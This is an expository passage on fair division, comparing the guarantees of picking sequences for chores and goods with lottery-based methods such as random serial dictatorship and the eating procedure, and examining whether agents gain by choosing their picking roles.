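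The ratio of 13/9 is the best possible for four agents against the chore share. Against the MMS, Feige and Huang proved only that no picking sequence can do better than 10/7, so the best ratio is between about 1.43 and 1.44.

Feige and Huang avoided checking the covering constraint separately for every group size by proving that, for four or more agents, an order for twice as many agents can be converted into one for the original number without worsening the ratio. Applying this three times reduces the problem to cases where the number of agents is a multiple of 8. They then divided the agents and the chores into blocks and wrote out an order for eight blocks of agents, which repeats after every 40 blocks of chores. This order keeps every agent's cost to at most 8/5 of her chore share.

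Eight blocks were few enough to check by hand. A computer check with 16,384 blocks showed that 1.543 is also achievable, although the paper does not write out a readable proof. A run with 16,384 individual agents failed at 1.542, so ridge orders can do little better than 1.543 against the chore share.

The fractions also limit how low the ratio ρ can go. In a large group with ρ = 3/2, the roles could together take only about 95% of the chores after the ridge. They could take all of them only when ρ reaches about 1.524, so no ridge order can have a lower ratio for large groups. An order that does not begin with a ridge has a ratio of at least 3/2. Feige and Huang therefore concluded that, with enough agents and chores, no picking sequence can guarantee less than 3/2 of the MMS.

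These orders protect agents against a few very costly chores, but divide chores less evenly when all are alike. With 21 equal chores and three agents, round robin gives each role seven. The ridge order gives role 1 five chores and the other two roles eight each. An agent in role 2 would envy role 1 even after dropping two of her chores. However, her cost is only 8/7 of her MMS, well within the limit of 7/5. A group that knows its chores are similar has good reason to prefer round robin.

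### Why the method fails for goods

No single chore is a larger burden than the MMS, so one unlucky chore can do only limited damage, but no such limit applies to goods. Suppose three agents divide nine goods, and Alice values two of them at 7 each and the other seven at 1 each. Her MMS is 7, because she can put each valuable good in its own bundle and the other seven in the third. If she picks third, both valuable goods may be gone before her first turn. She then needs all seven remaining goods to reach her MMS, but she gets only three of them under any sequence that gives each role three picks.

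Celine and colleagues used valuations of this kind to study recursively balanced sequences, but the example extends to every picking sequence. Number the roles by when they first pick, so that role *i* starts in round *i* or later. Suppose the agent in role *i* values *i* − 1 goods enough that each could fill a bundle by itself, and values all the others equally. The other agents take the valuable goods before she starts. Her MMS split spreads the equally valued goods over *n* − *i* + 1 bundles, so if there are many of them, her MMS is about 1/(*n* − *i* + 1) of their total value.

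To guarantee every role a fraction α of the MMS, the designer must therefore give role *i* about α/(*n* − *i* + 1) of all the picks. The picks cannot add up to more than the whole, so

α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≤ 1.

The sum in brackets is the *n*-th harmonic number, H_n, which grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*, so no constant fraction can be guaranteed for all group sizes. The guarantee is at most 6/11 for three agents and at most about 19% for a hundred.

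Aziz and colleagues credit Amanatidis and co-authors with showing that no method based on rankings can guarantee more than 1/H_n of the MMS, and Halpern and Shah with a method that guarantees at least half that, 1/(2H_n). The best fraction that rankings alone can guarantee is therefore of the order of 1/log *n*. Because a picking sequence can match any method based on rankings, some sequence must also guarantee 1/(2H_n), which is nearly 10% of the MMS for a hundred agents.

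Such a sequence cannot be recursively balanced. To reach the limit of 6/11 with three agents and many goods, the roles would need 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11 of the picks. The agent who starts last would get more than half the goods, and the other agents might envy that agent even after one good was removed from the larger share.

Recursively balanced sequences, which a designer needs for EF1, have much lower MMS guarantees. Celine and colleagues found that the guarantee depends almost entirely on the role that picks last in the first round. Let t_r be the position of that role's *r*-th pick in the list, and treat the end of the list as one more pick at position *m* + 1. The guarantee is the smallest value of (*r* − 1)/(t_r − *n*) over *r* ≥ 2. The formula follows from the example above. Just before position t_r, the role has picked *r* − 1 times. By then, t_r − *n* goods have been picked after the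 *n* − 1 valuable ones, and these might make up the holder's entire MMS.

The formula explains why the snake guarantees only a third with three agents and nine goods. Under 123 321 123, role 3 picks at positions 3, 4 and 9, and before its last pick it may have only two of six equally valued goods. Under 123 321 321, it picks at positions 3, 4 and 7, and the guarantee rises to 3/7. Role 3 then goes first in every later round, but its loss in the first round is so large that it still has the lowest guarantee.

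The exceptions are a few sequences with an incomplete second round, in which the role that picks second to last in the first round can do worse. Under the sequence 123 31, role 2 picks only once. If the agent in that role values the five goods at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, she may get a good worth 1 when her MMS is 2.

More rounds make the guarantee worse. With *k* complete rounds, the best recursively balanced sequence guarantees *k*/((*k* − 1)*n* + 1) of the MMS. As *k* grows, this falls towards 1/*n*, which every recursively balanced sequence guarantees. For a hundred agents and many goods, a designer who insists on EF1 can therefore promise only about 1% of the MMS, while one who gives up EF1 can promise nearly 10%, which is still little protection.

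### Methods that use more than rankings

Methods that let agents compare whole bundles can do considerably better. One, by Barman and Krishnamurthy, also hands out chores from the most burdensome down, but decides who gets each one as it goes, choosing an agent who envies nobody. If a group of agents would all be better off passing their bundles around in a circle, they do so before the next chore is assigned.

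Barman and Krishnamurthy had proved that no agent's cost exceeds (4*n* − 1)/(3*n*) times her MMS. Feige and Huang showed that the same ratio holds for a stricter standard, the *anyprice share* (APS). In the definition for chores and equal entitlements, someone else sets prices for the chores that add up to 1, and the agent must take chores with a total price of at least 1/*n*. Her APS is the lowest cost she can be sure not to exceed, whatever the prices. The APS is never above her MMS, because at least one bundle in her MMS split must have a price of 1/*n* or more.

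In their proof, Feige and Huang consider the chore that first takes an agent's cost above her APS. They scale her APS to 1 and write *c* for the cost of the chore. She envied nobody before receiving it, so her bundle then cost at most 1 − *c*/*n*. They use a suitable set of prices to show that *c* is at most 1/3. She receives no chores after this one, so her final cost is at most 1 + (1 − 1/*n*)/3, which equals (4*n* − 1)/(3*n*).

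The ratio is exact for this method. If three agents all assign costs of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 to seven chores, their MMS is 9. After six chores, each agent has a bundle that costs 8, and the last chore raises one agent's cost to 11.

| Agents | Achieved by a picking sequence | Lower limit for any picking sequence | Barman and Krishnamurthy's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| 3 | 7/5 | 7/5 | 11/9 |
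| 4 | 13/9 | 10/7 | 5/4 |
| Many | 8/5 (1.543 by computer) | 3/2 | just under 4/3 |

Huang and Segal-Halevi give the best ratio that holds for every number of agents, 13/11 (about 1.18). Ezra and Garbuz trace the earlier improvements from 2 to 4/3 and then to 11/9. According to *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (2025), much of this progress came from treating chores like objects packed into bins or jobs scheduled on machines.

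The unavoidable loss approaches zero as the number of agents *n* grows, as it does for goods. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, proved that for any ε above zero, if there are enough agents, some allocation keeps every agent's chore cost to at most 1 + ε times her MMS. Ezra and Garbuz showed that the excess cannot shrink faster than a constant divided by (log *n*)².

The proven bound on the excess for chores is a constant times (log log *n* / log *n*)^(1/24), and that factor is still about 0.93 for a million agents. For groups of ordinary size, such as a dormitory or a hospital ward, 13/11 is the more useful figure.

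Lin, Liu and colleagues also showed that their method works when agents only say which of two bundles they prefer, without putting numbers on the chores. The lack of numbers alone therefore does not explain why picking sequences fall short. A ranking of single chores does not show whether one hard chore is worse than three easy ones, which a fair division often depends on. But asking about bundles can take many questions. Their bound on the number of questions grows with the eighth power of the number of agents, whereas a picking sequence asks for one choice per chore.

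The gap is wider for goods, where other methods guarantee each agent 7/9 of her MMS for any number of agents. That guarantee does not include fair chances, but requiring them does not prevent a smaller gap. A lottery that rounds a fractional allocation is proportional ex-ante and still gives every agent at least half of a share that is never below her MMS.

For chores, the 4/3 lottery of Lin, Wu and Zhou likewise gives each agent a proportional expected cost and a lower limit on cost than any picking sequence can guarantee in a large group. They also have a lottery for large groups in which every outcome would meet every agent's MMS if the group could discard a few chores. The number discarded becomes negligible relative to the number of agents as the group grows.

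## Does drawing roles at random remove envy?

Drawing roles at random removes envy when there are two agents. If an agent's valuation is additive and she can expect at least half of her value for all the goods, she cannot value the other agent's expected bundle above her own. With three or more agents, someone can expect more than her proportional share and still prefer another agent's expected bundle. Because she can discover this only if she knows what the others want, Feige and Huang propose a different definition of envy, under which drawing roles uniformly at random always removes it.

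### Three goods and one pick each

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take turns in a uniformly random order, and each takes their favorite remaining good from *a*, *b* and *c*. Economists call this procedure *random serial dictatorship*. Alice values the goods at 10, 9 and 0. Bob ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*, and Carol ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. The table groups the six possible orders into pairs in which Alice and Carol swap places.

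| Picking order | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets | Alice's good, worth to her | Carol's good, worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | *a* | *c* | *b* | 10 | 9 |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | *c* | *a* | *b* | 0 | 9 |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | *a* | *c* | *b* | 10 | 9 |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | *a* | *c* | *b* | 10 | 9 |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | *b* | *a* | *c* | 9 | 0 |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | *c* | *a* | *b* | 0 | 9 |

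Alice gets *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/6 and *c* with probability 1/3. Her expected value is 6.5, slightly above her proportional share of 6.33. Carol gets *b* with probability 5/6 and *c* with probability 1/6. Alice values those chances at 7.5, so she envies Carol.

The envy comes from the first pair of orders, where Bob competes with Alice for her favourite good but never with Carol for hers. When Alice picks first and Carol last, Alice takes *a*, Bob takes *c*, and Carol gets *b*. When Carol picks first and Alice last, Carol takes *b*, Bob takes *a*, and Alice is left with *c*.

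Bogomolnaia and Moulin discovered this kind of envy in a similar case. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) report in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* that researchers still often assume the procedure is envy-free, as Wikipedia's article on it did until recently. The usual argument is that everyone has the same chance of each place in the order, and nobody can gain by pretending to have someone else's ranking. Both statements are true, but they don't rule out envy. If Alice picked according to Carol's ranking, two agents would be competing for *b*, so she would not get Carol's chances, and her expected value would fall to 6.17.

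The envy also remains if the group uses each order in turn, as Freeman and colleagues point out. Over six months with the same three goods, Alice would receive goods she values at 39, while she would value Carol's at 45. A shorter rota can make the envy worse. With the orders Alice–Bob–Carol, Carol–Alice–Bob and Bob–Carol–Alice, everyone still gets at least her proportional share over three months. But Alice values her own goods at 20 and Carol's at 27 in total, because Carol gets *b* every month.

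### How large the envy can be

Connor and colleagues show that the same pairing of orders limits Alice's envy of Carol. Each order in which Alice picks before Carol is paired with the order that swaps them. In the original order, Alice values her own good at least as highly as Carol's. In the swapped order, Carol chooses from the same goods Alice chose from in the original order, so Alice values Carol's choice no more than the good she took in the original order. Over the two orders, Carol's goods are therefore worth at most twice as much to Alice as her own.

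The true limit is lower. *Breaking the Envy Cycle* (Feldman, Mauras and colleagues, 2023) constructs cases in which the ratio approaches √2 (about 1.41), and Connor and colleagues proved that it never exceeds √2 when each agent receives one good. In the example, the ratio is 7.5/6.5 (about 1.15), and it would rise towards 1.25 if Alice valued *b* almost as much as *a*.

When agents pick several goods, the worst ratio depends on whether they keep the same order. If they draw one order and use it in every round, as in randomised round robin, the ratio is somewhere between 1.5 and 1.71. If they draw a new order for each round, it is again exactly √2. Redrawing preserves the other guarantees. The sequence is still recursively balanced, so every outcome is EF1, and the lottery remains proportional. A group that wants to keep random picking but limit envy therefore has good reason to redraw the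 order each round.

These limits assume additive valuations. Connor and colleagues found that when extra goods add less and less value, the ratio can exceed 2 under either method but stays below 2.71. For some broader classes of valuations, the worst ratio equals the number of rounds, so there is no fixed limit.

### Envy based on rankings alone

Whether Alice feels envy depends on how much she values each item, not just on how she ranks them, because her chances are better than Carol's in one respect and worse in another. If she valued *b* at less than 7.5, with *a* still worth 10 and *c* worth nothing, she would feel no envy under the random order.

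| | Alice's chance of *a* | Alice's chance of *a* or *b* | Carol's chance of *a* | Carol's chance of *a* or *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Eating procedure | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

A stricter definition of envy-freeness removes this dependence on numbers. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another for Alice if, for every *k*, it gives her in expectation at least as many of her *k* favourite goods as the other does. A randomised allocation is *SD-envy-free* if, by each agent's own ranking, her lottery stochastically dominates everyone else's.

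This is equivalent to being envy-free for every additive valuation that fits the agents' rankings. With one good each, Alice's expected value is

(v(a) − v(b)) × P(a) + (v(b) − v(c)) × P(a or b) + v(c),

where P stands for her probability of getting the good or goods in brackets. Neither difference in value can be negative, so if both of her probabilities are at least as high as Carol's, her expected value must be at least as high too. If one of them were lower, we could choose values that make the corresponding difference large enough to create envy.

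*The Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms with Minimum Quotas* (2020) also defines *weak* envy-freeness, which rules out only the case where another agent's lottery differs from an agent's own and dominates it. The random order satisfies this in the example, since only Alice and Bob have any chance of *a*, and Alice's chance of *a* or *b* is higher than Bob's. But an agent may still prefer another's lottery, given her own values for the items.

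### Eating instead of picking

The eating procedure, also called *probabilistic serial*, treats each good as divisible. All agents eat at a speed of one good per unit of time, always from their favourite remaining good. The fraction of a good that an agent eats becomes that agent's probability of receiving it.

1. Alice and Bob start on *a*, and Carol starts on *b*. At time 1/2, *a* is gone, and Alice and Bob have had half each.
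2. Alice moves to the remaining half of *b*, which she shares with Carol, while Bob moves to *c*. At time 3/4, *b* is gone. Alice has had a quarter of it and Carol three quarters.
3. All three eat what is left of *c*. By time 1, Bob has had half of it and the other two a quarter each.

Alice now has an expected value of 7.25 and values Carol's chances at 6.75, so she no longer envies Carol. The method always removes such envy, and the lottery is even SD-envy-free, because each agent eats only from her *k* favourite goods until they run out. Everyone eats at the same speed, so nobody else can have eaten more of those goods than she has.

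We can turn the fractions into a lottery by keeping the three outcomes that the random order produces and changing only their probabilities.

| Alice, Bob and Carol get | Probability with a random order | Probability with eating |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Moving a probability of 1/12 from the second outcome to the third is enough to remove the envy. This leaves Carol worse off, since her chance of getting *b* falls from 5/6 to 3/4. It also makes the draw depend on the agents' preferences, because their rankings determine the right probabilities.

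Under eating, an agent may gain by misreporting her ranking. Suppose Carol values *b* at 10, *a* at 9 and *c* at 0. If she is honest, her expected value is 7.5. If she claims to like *a* best, all three agents start on *a* and get a third each, and she then shares *b* equally with Alice. Her expected value rises to 8. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) describes this as the main trade-off between the two procedures. When each agent gets one good, honesty is always best for an agent under a random order, but she may envy others. Eating prevents envy but can reward a false ranking.

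### Lotteries for several goods

When there are more goods than agents, the outcomes must also be EF1. Freeman and colleagues achieved this by alternating between eating and drawing. The agents eat for one unit of time, so each has fractions that add up to one good. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem turns these fractions into a lottery in which each agent receives one whole good that she had started to eat. The agents then repeat the process with the remaining goods, and only in the last round can there be too few goods for every agent to receive one.

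Each round of eating is envy-free regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and expected values add up over the rounds, so the whole lottery is envy-free ex-ante. The outcomes are EF1 for the same reason as in round robin. An agent starts eating a good only when every good she prefers has been fully eaten, so the good she wins in one round is at least as valuable to her as anything another agent can win in the next.

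Aziz's simpler method runs the eating procedure to the end and makes a single draw. It divides each agent into *clones*, one for each unit of time. The first clone holds what the agent ate in the first unit, the second what she ate in the next, and so on. The draw then gives each clone one of the goods it ate. Dummy goods worth nothing fill out the last unit.

Micha works through a case with three agents and four goods in *Fair Division 3*. With new goods *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, suppose Alice ranks them *w*, *y*, *x*, *z*; Bob ranks them *w*, *z*, *x*, *y*; and Carol ranks them *x*, *w*, *y*, *z*. Eating all four goods takes 4/3 units of time, so each agent has two clones.

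| Clone | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, first | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, second | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 2/3 |
| Bob, first | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bob, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Carol, first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol, second | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 2/3 |

Carol's first clone always gets *x*. Half the time, Alice's first clone gets *w*, Bob's gets *z*, and *y* goes to the second clone of either Alice or Carol with equal probability. Otherwise, Bob's first clone gets *w*, Alice's gets *y*, and the remaining good *z* usually goes to Bob. In the first case, Alice can end up with both *w* and *y* while Bob has only *z*. If *w* were removed from her bundle, Bob would not envy her, because he prefers *z* to *y*.

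The EF1 proof compares clones across agents. Anything Bob's second clone eats was still available while Alice's first clone was eating, so Alice likes whatever her first clone ate at least as much as anything Bob's second clone eats. The same holds for Alice's second clone and Bob's third, and so on.

The two methods can give different chances. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, two agents both like *g₁* best and *g₄* least, but one prefers *g₂* to *g₃* and the other prefers *g₃* to *g₂*. Uninterrupted eating gives each agent the middle good she prefers. With a draw after the first unit of time, each agent might miss that good, and each has a one-in-four chance of getting the middle good the other prefers. Both would therefore gain by trading chances.

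### The rounding lemma

The clone method also yields a more general result, the rounding lemma of Babaioff and colleagues, which they trace back to work on scheduling from 1990. The lemma states that every fractional allocation has a faithful implementation, meaning a lottery that preserves each agent's expected value and keeps her value in every outcome within one item's value of it. That item is the most valuable one she held only in part, and her values in any two outcomes also differ by at most its value to her. If *f* of the fractions in the table lie strictly between 0 and 1, the lottery needs at most *f* + 1 outcomes.

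To prove the lemma, we again divide each agent into clones, but this time by her own ranking. Her first clone gets her most valuable fractions, adding up to one unit, her second gets the next most valuable unit, and so on. Suppose three agents each get a third of the six goods that Alice values at 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Alice's first clone can receive the good worth 10, 8 or 6, and her second the good worth 5, 4 or 3. Her bundle is worth 12 on average and always between 9 and 15, the same range as her floors under round robin.

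In general, the worst item a clone can receive is at least as valuable as the best item the next clone can receive. The values of the best and worst possible bundles therefore differ by at most the value of the best item the first clone can receive.

Babaioff and colleagues note that an equal split of every good, rounded in this way, is envy-free ex-ante and Prop1 ex-post. It need not be EF1, because each agent's clones follow her own ranking rather than a shared timetable. If Bob's tastes differ from Alice's, one of his clones might receive her favourite good and the other her second favourite, while she gets only her third and sixth. If she values her second favourite more than her own two goods together, she would envy Bob even after her favourite was removed from his bundle. The eating procedure prevents this because everyone consumes the goods over the same period.

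Feldman and colleagues use eating only for the first unit of time. They then give out the remaining goods one by one to agents whom nobody envies, using the circular exchanges of bundles that Barman and Krishnamurthy use for chores, but drawing the exchanges at random. This weakens ex-ante fairness, since an agent may value another's chances at up to twice her own. But every outcome is EF1, and the method works for all *subadditive* valuations, in which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

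### Goods and chores in the same lottery

Eating also works for chores, with each agent starting on the least burdensome one. Freeman and colleagues found that a direct adaptation of their method guarantees only that envy disappears after two chores are removed (EF2), but a small change restores EF1. The change is to add enough dummy chores that burden no one to complete every round. Agents eat these first, so the round with fewer real chores comes at the beginning.

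A mixture of goods and chores is harder. Suppose two agents divide a good that each values at 1 and a chore that each values at −1. If they toss a separate coin for each item, half the time one gets the good and the other gets the chore. The agent with the chore remains envious whether we remove the chore from her bundle or the good from the other's, so the outcome is not EF1. If they toss one coin for both items, one agent gets a bundle with a net value of zero and the other gets nothing, so neither envies the other. Each agent has the same chance of getting each item in both lotteries, but the second always gives both items to the same agent.

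In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores*, Aziz, Bu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any number of agents with additive valuations, some lottery is envy-free ex-ante and EF1 ex-post, even when one agent's chore is another's good. Separate lotteries for goods and chores guarantee only EF2.

The method first packs items together until each agent wants at most one package and no package is good enough to make up for any remaining chore. If more chores than agents remain, a package goes to an agent who wants it and receives a chore in the first round of the chore lottery. It can go to someone without a first-round chore only if nobody with one wants it. Each agent who wants the package must still have an equal chance of getting it, and most of the proof shows that the two lotteries can meet both conditions.

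The result relies on knowing how much agents value the items. Aziz and colleagues show that the guarantees can conflict if they must hold for every valuation that fits the rankings. Their example uses the same three rankings as the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, and adds three chores that everyone ranks alike, from mild to medium to hard. In every acceptable outcome, each agent receives one good and one chore, and any agent who prefers another agent's good has a milder chore than that other agent.

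These conditions leave only the three outcomes for the goods that the eating lottery uses, again with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the first, Bob prefers Alice's good, so he needs a milder chore than hers. In the other two, Alice prefers Bob's good, so she needs the milder chore. Alice must therefore have a milder chore than Bob exactly half the time. Since all agents rank the chores alike, each must get each chore with probability 1/3. Alice therefore gets the mild chore with probability 1/3. Otherwise, her chore is milder than Bob's only when she gets the medium one, Bob the hard one and Carol the mild one, so this allocation must have probability 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. But the third outcome requires this allocation, because Carol prefers both of the other agents' goods and Alice prefers Bob's. That outcome has probability 1/4, which is more than 1/6, so no lottery can satisfy all the conditions,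 and EF2 is the best possible guarantee.

### Envy for an agent who expects the worst

All these results concern the agents' chances given what everyone will actually pick. Feige and Huang object that agents in a picking sequence choose one at a time and don't know beforehand what the others will pick, so Alice's expectations depend on her beliefs about the others.

Feige and Huang therefore assume that an agent expects the others to act against her, so she values each role at its floor. She envies another agent if, by her valuation, that agent's rounds have a higher floor than hers. When the roles are random, she compares the two floors before the draw. Feige and Huang call a procedure without such envy *envy-free for risk-averse agents*. When entitlements are unequal, they require only that no agent envy someone with a smaller entitlement.

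In the example with three goods, Alice values the three roles at 10, 9 and 0. A uniform draw gives her and Carol the same chance of each role, so Alice values both of their prospects at 6.33 and envies nobody. The same reasoning applies to every picking sequence and every additive valuation.

"Risk-averse" usually describes someone who prefers a safe result to a gamble with the same average. Ex-ante envy-freeness does not account for this preference, as Sharma notes in *Oral Qualifying Exam*. Feige and Huang's risk-averse agent is instead pessimistic about other people's choices. SD-envy-freeness covers risk aversion in the usual sense when each agent receives one good, because a cautious agent still ranks the goods in the same order.

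There is a good case for their definition when strangers divide things once. Alice needs to know both Bob's and Carol's rankings to work out that Carol's chances are worth 7.5, and agents never report their rankings in a picking sequence. The test also rejects some procedures, such as a fixed order that always lets Alice pick first. But once the roles are drawn uniformly, the procedure passes whatever the agents' preferences or the picking sequence. The test therefore adds little to the requirement that the procedure treat everyone alike.

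It also uses what Alice would fear in Carol's place instead of Carol's actual prospects. Feige and Huang acknowledge that an agent with other beliefs may feel envy, for example if she thinks the others will pick in a way that helps Carol. In the three-good example, Bob does help Carol, because he never wants *b*. If the group divided the same goods every month, Alice would soon notice this and have little reason to keep believing that Carol's chances were no better than her own.

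## Is it better to let agents choose their roles?

Letting agents choose roles in random order gives each of them at least as good a guarantee as a uniform draw, provided she can tell which roles suit her. A uniform draw may give an agent a role she dislikes while someone else holds the one she wants and would happily swap. Feige and Huang address this with a strategic preliminary stage, in which the agents line up in a uniformly random order and each in turn takes one of the remaining roles. The agents then pick items as before. Feige and Huang needed the stage for agents with unequal responsibilities, who choose by priority, but they note that it can also help when entitlements are equal.

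An agent needs a way to compare roles before she can choose one. A risk-averse agent, in Feige and Huang's sense, values a role by the least it guarantees her. For chores, she judges it by the highest cost it could leave her with.

### Two agents and three chores

In Feige and Huang's example, two agents divide three chores under the picking sequence 112. Alice rates the burden of the chores at 6, 4 and 4, and Bob rates it at 6, 2 and 2. Whoever has role 1 takes the two lighter chores, and the other agent is left with the heavy one.

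| How the agents get their roles | Alice's cost | Bob's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with Alice in role 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Uniform draw | 7 on average | 5 on average |
| Choosing in random order | 6 | 4 |

Alice prefers role 2, because one chore at 6 is better than two at 4 each. Bob prefers role 1, where he bears 4 instead of 6. They want different roles, so each gets their preferred one no matter who chooses first. Both are then certain to bear less than their proportional shares, which are 7 for Alice and 5 for Bob. An organiser could have fixed the same assignment in advance, but only by knowing the agents' costs.

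The example extends to any number of agents *n*. There are *n* + 1 chores, and role 1 takes two of them while every other role takes one. All but two of the chores cost everyone 3. The last two cost Bob 1 each and everyone else 2 each. Bob wants role 1, which costs him 2 instead of 3. The others want to avoid it because it would cost them 4, and there are enough other roles for all of them, so Bob always gets role 1. Everyone again bears less than their proportional share, but in a large group the gain is small for everyone except Bob. With ten agents, the others each bear 3 instead of an average of 3.1.

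### Why choosing keeps the proportional guarantee

Suppose Alice ranks the *n* roles by their floors, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_n, and always takes the best one left.

1. For any *j*, she is among the first *j* agents to choose with probability *j*/*n*.
2. If she is, at most *j* − 1 roles are gone when her turn comes. At least one of her *j* favourite roles is still there, so she gets one of them.
3. Her probability P_j of getting one of her *j* favourite roles is therefore at least *j*/*n*. A uniform draw makes it exactly *j*/*n*, so her lottery over roles stochastically dominates the uniform one.
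4. Her expected floor is w_n plus the sum of (w_j − w_{j+1}) × P_j for *j* from 1 to *n* − 1. None of these differences is negative, so replacing each P_j by *j*/*n* cannot raise the total. The replacement gives the plain average of the floors, which is her proportional share.

The argument doesn't depend on the other agents' choices, so it holds even if they all try to take the roles she wants. The counting is the same as for the greedy picker, who got *k*/*n* of her *k* favourite goods, with roles in place of goods. For chores, the inequalities in step 4 are reversed.

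The ex-post guarantees survive as well, just as they do under a uniform draw.

### Where the gain comes from

Alice and Bob agree about which chore is worst but differ in how much worse it is than the others, and a ranking of single items does not show this difference. The same can happen with goods. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol rank six goods in the same order, each values the whole set at 36, and the picking sequence is 123321.

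| Agent | Values of the six goods | Floor in role 1 | Floor in role 2 | Floor in role 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Bob | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Carol | 10, 9, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

Role 1 gets the best and worst goods, while role 3 gets two middle-ranked goods. Each agent prefers a different role, so letting them choose guarantees each agent 13, whereas a uniform draw gives each 12 on average.

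Agents would gain nothing by choosing their roles under the sequence 123123. Role 1 picks before role 2 in every round, and role 2 before role 3, so every agent prefers the roles in that order, whatever the goods are worth. If the agents choose in random order, the first takes role 1, the second takes role 2, and the result is the same as assigning the roles uniformly at random. Agents can benefit from choosing only if the roles involve a trade-off, as they do in the snake sequence.

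Letting agents choose their roles also does not help if they all have the same valuation, whatever the sequence. It therefore cannot improve a sequence's worst-case ratio to the MMS, since all agents might have the costs that make a role as bad as possible, and one of them must take that role.

Two new soccer clubs happened to want different things in 2016. According to Atlanta United (2016), a coin toss decided whether it or Minnesota United would choose first among six methods of acquiring players, and a club got priority in any method it chose. Atlanta won and took first pick of the players whom existing clubs had left unprotected. Minnesota then took first pick of the college players. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota United gains first pick in MLS SuperDraft* (2016), Minnesota's sporting director said he would have chosen this even if he had won the toss, but he said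 so afterward, when he had good reason to sound satisfied.

An organiser who knows nothing about the agents has no basis for giving a position to one rather than another. In *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First*, Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) study sequences in which each agent takes all her items at once and later agents may take more. They assume that an item's value depends only on its place in an agent's ranking, and that all agents share the same scale. In their model, who gets which position makes no difference to welfare before the rankings are known, but it can make a difference afterwards. The agents know their own rankings, and their scales may differ, so they can use information that the organiser lacks.

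### What choosing asks of the agents

Agents don't have to compare bundles when they follow a picking sequence, but they do when they choose a role. Each agent must work out which items each role would leave her with in the worst case and add up their values. The arithmetic is easy if she can put numbers on the items, but many people can't do so reliably.

Alice can also lose her proportional guarantee if she misjudges the roles. Suppose the three chores cost both her and Bob 6, 4 and 4, but she wrongly believes that role 1 is the lighter one. She takes it if she chooses first, and Bob leaves it to her if he chooses first. Her cost is always 8, whereas a uniform draw would give her an average of 7. Even if she knew she couldn't tell the roles apart and tossed a coin when choosing first, her average would be 7.5, because Bob would still take the lighter role whenever he chose first. A uniform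 draw protects agents from this disadvantage even if they know nothing about the roles.

Fantasy sports provide some evidence on both the gains and the difficulty. In these contests, participants called owners draft real athletes and score points from the athletes' statistics. Some organisers have each owner rank the draft slots, then put the owners in random order and give each the slot they ranked highest among those still free. Ambrosius's *How Are KDS Preferences Working For The Main Event?* gives the rankings from three baseball leagues of 15 owners each. Where 1 is an owner's first choice, the average rank of the slots received was 5.13, 6.53 and 5.67 in the three leagues. A uniform draw would give an average of 8, and so would choosing if all the rankings were identical.

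The owners gained because their preferences differed, though not by much. Of the 45 owners, 31 put slot 1 first, and 16 listed the slots in plain numerical order. Some of those 16 may have left a default list unchanged. NFC's *Rules* for another contest run by the same organisation describe a list that starts in numerical order until the owner edits it. That contest has 15 teams and 50 rounds, so valuing the slots properly would mean ranking 750 players and adding up 50 values for every slot.

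A slot that an owner ranks highly is not necessarily a good one. Gray (2026), in *What Is the Best Draft Slot in the FBG Online Championship?*, reports four years of results from a football contest in which two of the 12 teams in each league advance. Teams in slot 1 advanced 41% less often than the average team, the worst record of any slot. Because the contest covers a different sport, this doesn't prove the baseball owners wrong. Over the four years, slot 2 ranked eleventh and slot 6 ranked third, but in the most recent season they ranked fourth and eleventh. With results this noisy, even an owner who studies them may struggle to rank the slots.

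### When the floor is a poor guide

The proof shows that choosing a role improves what an agent is guaranteed, but she can actually end up with a worse outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob divide goods *x*, *y* and *z* under the sequence 122. Alice values them at 10, 6 and 3, and Bob values them at 3, 4 and 5.

Alice's floor is 10 in role 1 and 9 in role 2, so she wants role 1. Bob's is 5 in role 1 and 7 in role 2, so he wants role 2. If they choose roles, Alice always gets *x*, worth 10 to her, and Bob gets the other two goods. But if Alice had role 2, Bob would take *z* first and leave her *x* and *y*, worth 16 to her, so a uniform draw would give her 13 on average. Bob gains from the choice because he gets 9 for certain instead of 7 on average.

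Alice would have chosen role 2 if she had known Bob's tastes. Her caution makes sense between strangers, but choosing roles by their floors may not help everyone in a group whose members know each other well.

Strategic picking makes roles still harder to judge. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) reports that when two strategic agents pick in turn, moving an agent's turns earlier never hurts her. With three or more, picking earlier can leave her worse off. The floor of a role never falls when its turns move earlier, so in such cases comparing floors can favor the role that is worse for her.

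### Matching and eating

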